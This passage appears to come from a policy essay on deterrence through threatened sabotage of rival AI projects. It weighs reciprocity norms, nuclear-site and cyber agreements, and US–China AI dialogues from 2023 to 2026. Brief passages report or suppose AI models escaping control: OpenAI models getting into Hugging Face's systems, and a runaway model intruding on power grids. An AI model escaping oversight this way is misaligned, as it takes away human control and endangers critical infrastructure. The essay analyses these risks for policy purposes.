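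Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that even a credible threat would deter a rival. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as a state whose project is destroyed. Suppose State B values a finished system at 100, and State A has a 90% chance of destroying the project. State B gets nothing if it stops, but continuing has an expected value of 10, before costs. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the threat makes the rival spend money on protection and encourages it to choose less dangerous methods. But to make State B stop, State A would have to threaten something besides the project or offer something in return, such as stopping its own project. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI.

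The critics also object that victims may not know who sabotaged them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because a developer will fear sabotage whoever carries it out. They are right about the developer, but an anonymous saboteur has little reason to fear retaliation. Russia, for example, could ruin an American training run and leave the United States to blame China.

### Should norms accept disruption?

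Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that a threat to sabotage it can be proportionate self-defence. They say norms should become more accepting of efforts to disrupt such projects as governments come to understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have seemed absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

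This change in norms would require a much wider right of self-defence than the law now recognises, because a training run is not an armed attack. Calling a training run a "bid for dominance" also means judging its purpose, so a government that wanted to slow a competitor could apply the phrase to any large run unless states had already agreed on a definition and inspections.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will describe what happens at about 25 per cent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it will then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. These are personal judgments, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Using 80 per cent at each step would give 51 per cent,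 while using 50 per cent would give 13 per cent.

Even if the standoff begins, it may not last. Delaney expects each side to feel pressure to attempt a secret breakout first unless it can verify that the other is complying. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the standoff as a temporary period in which states would have reasons to develop verification. But keeping projects vulnerable to rivals conflicts with keeping them safe from thieves. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see and sabotage their work. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends strong protection for model weights against terrorists, but a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to a skilled criminal gang.

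### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have kept a rule of restraint for more than three decades without a court or an enforcer. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared a similar Indian attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly, and it came into force in 1991. They exchanged lists of the protected sites, with coordinates, every 1 January from 1992 to 2026.

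India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities after the Kargil war of 1999 and the crisis of 2001–02. In May 2025 they attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones. Social media users claimed that India had hit a suspected nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but India denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. Nobody has established that either country broke the ban on attacking nuclear facilities. The lists may not be fully reliable, since each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one.

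The agreement covers acts that are hard to hide and easy to retaliate against in kind. Radioactive fallout might also drift back over the attacker, so the temptation to attack is small. If *T* were 3.2 instead of 5 in the earlier example, a *δ* of 0.09 would be enough to sustain restraint. The record is still weak evidence that the agreement restrained either country, because both have nuclear weapons and might have avoided these targets anyway.

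A similar agreement could protect data centres that serve hospitals, power grids and banks. Extending it to frontier training would be much harder, because a state that fears a rival's breakthrough has a great deal to gain from breaking the rule. The two governments would also have to keep training runs out of the listed data centres, or each would suspect the other of hiding its most important project there.

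### The cyber norms of 2015

In July 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under them, states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, should not attack each other's computer emergency teams, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. The General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms, and every UN member endorsed them again in 2021.

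Five months after the experts agreed, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies and hospitals around the world, causing damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, but Russia denied responsibility and did not hand the men over. In 2024 the United States and several allies accused Chinese state hackers of placing themselves inside American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis, which China denied. It is not clear that the United States has held back either. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had planted code in Russia's power grid.

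Reciprocity was weak in these cases. Investigators needed months or years to name a culprit, and the penalties were mainly sanctions and indictments, which harmed Russia far less than a blackout would have. Governments can also easily evade the wording by denying that their operations breach international law. Great powers do seem to have avoided openly causing deadly cyber disasters in each other's countries, though fear of a military response explains this at least as well as the norms do.

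A bilateral promise worked somewhat better for a time. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported far fewer Chinese intrusions by mid-2016, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials had accused China of breaking it.

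A ban on corrupting training runs would resemble the cyber norms much more than the India–Pakistan agreement. The victim might blame a software fault, the attacker could deny responsibility, and both governments would want to keep the ability to corrupt training runs themselves.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to hold government talks on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The two sides met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

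When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators held the first session in September as part of their trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng run those talks, so the dialogue has senior leadership, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

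Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports the same commitment from China's foreign ministry. In November, Bessent said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The two governments scheduled another session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

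After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government included this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control, but not specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

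None of these commitments prohibits either country from sabotaging or bombing the other's AI projects or denying them chips. After the September summit, Trump rejected any slowdown, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its work while it was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government that expects to keep a large lead has little reason to accept the inspections that a stable version of MAIM depends on.

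The incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If a runaway Chinese model broke into American power companies, Beijing could tell Washington that the model was out of control before Washington treated the intrusion as an attack. Players in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise identified this need. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems as a reason to keep talking, but complains that China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue. The American and Chinese militaries are also discussing an agreement on preventing accidents, which would matter if a dispute over AI led to a military confrontation. The Korea Times reports slow progress, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

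### China's position on sovereignty

China describes its position on AI largely in terms of sovereignty. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, called for respect for every country's "digital sovereignty" and its right to choose its own partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). He was responding to a report that Washington would tell members of its AI partnership not to join rival initiatives. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that in November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for new international rules, drawn up under the United Nations, on AI's cybersecurity risks.

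Beijing applies the idea to economic measures as well as intrusions. It called the November restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports that the commerce ministry said they interfered with China's normal cooperation with other countries. Under the International Court of Justice's approach in the Nicaragua case, such measures would probably not breach the rule of non-intervention. Washington regards them as ordinary export policy, while Beijing regards them as interference. A reciprocal rule works badly when the two sides disagree about what breaks it, because each can see its own retaliation as justified and the other's as a new offence.

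China may not follow its own principle. Its officials have discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models, and Western governments accuse it of extensive hacking, which it denies. But reciprocity only requires that a state want others to stay out of its networks, and a state that routinely breaks into foreign networks can still sincerely want that.

### Rules of coexistence or shared values

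Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much order states can create when they do not share political values. Pluralists think such states can agree only on minimal rules of coexistence, such as respecting each other's independence, keeping agreements and limiting violence. Hedley Bull argued in the 1960s that trying to enforce justice without agreement on what it requires would weaken those rules. Solidarists think states can share enough values to agree that some conduct justifies intervention. Nicholas Wheeler's *Saving Strangers* (2000) defends this view for mass atrocities.

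For AI, the pluralist position is stronger on restraint than on intervention. The United States and China can agree not to bomb each other's data centres without agreeing about democracy or censorship. Agreeing on when states may intervene is harder, because someone has to decide which systems are intolerable. If State A acted against State B's surveillance of dissidents, it would be enforcing values that State B's government rejects, and State B would treat the act as an attack on its political system.

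States that don't share values can sometimes cooperate against a danger they both fear. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different political systems, but both supported the 1968 treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China might similarly help each other shut down an AI that had escaped everyone's control. But states that agree about a danger can still disagree about who may act against it. The White House reported after the September summit that Trump and Xi agreed Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, yet China had condemned the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

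MAIM is meant to work without shared values or a shared authority, since each state would enforce its own view of what threatens it. This makes it easier to start than a treaty but harder to keep within limits, because a state that accepts sabotage of its own projects needs some confidence that its rival will not go beyond the agreed level of escalation.

### Which principles reciprocity can support

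A principle has the best chance of surviving on reciprocity alone if the victim can quickly see a breach, identify who committed it and respond in a way that hurts the offender. The rules and tests from earlier sections vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Principle | Can reciprocity alone support it? |
|---|---|
| Do not bomb data centres | Yes between powers that can retaliate, unless one expects AI to end the contest |
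| Do not disrupt hospitals and banks | Partly, because both sides have such services but attackers may hide |
| Do not corrupt training runs | Rarely, because the victim may not notice or know whom to blame |
| Do not enter foreign networks to spy | No, because both sides gain from spying and expect it |
| Warn others of dangerous AI incidents | Usually, because a warning is cheap and can prevent a mistaken attack |
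| Have strong evidence before acting | Only weakly, because much of the evidence is secret |
| Judge all countries' systems by the same standard | No, because each state can favour its own developers |
| Keep harm proportionate | Only towards victims who can retaliate |
| Let a collective body decide or review | No, because this needs an institution that both sides accept |

The evidence from economic pressure is mixed. China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the two governments later reached a truce, which they extended in September 2026. Each government could see and measure what the other had done. Retaliation limited the dispute but did not end it, since Washington still tightened its rules on remote computing two months after the extension.

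Reciprocity also leaves weaker countries exposed. If a Malaysian data centre loses its Chinese customers under an American rule, Malaysia has no comparable way to punish the United States. Iranian drones hit the Amazon buildings in the United Arab Emirates even though it was not among the countries bombing Iran, so its own restraint did not protect it.

If State A and State B are equally strong, and State A expects the company's system to cause serious but limited damage, State A has good reason not to bomb the data centre. It would be more tempted to corrupt the training run in secret. If State A believes the system will leave it permanently at State B's mercy, the threat of ordinary retaliation may not restrain it, and a promise from State B would not reassure it. State B would have to let State A verify that the company was not building such a system, or limit the project in a way State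 B could not quickly reverse.
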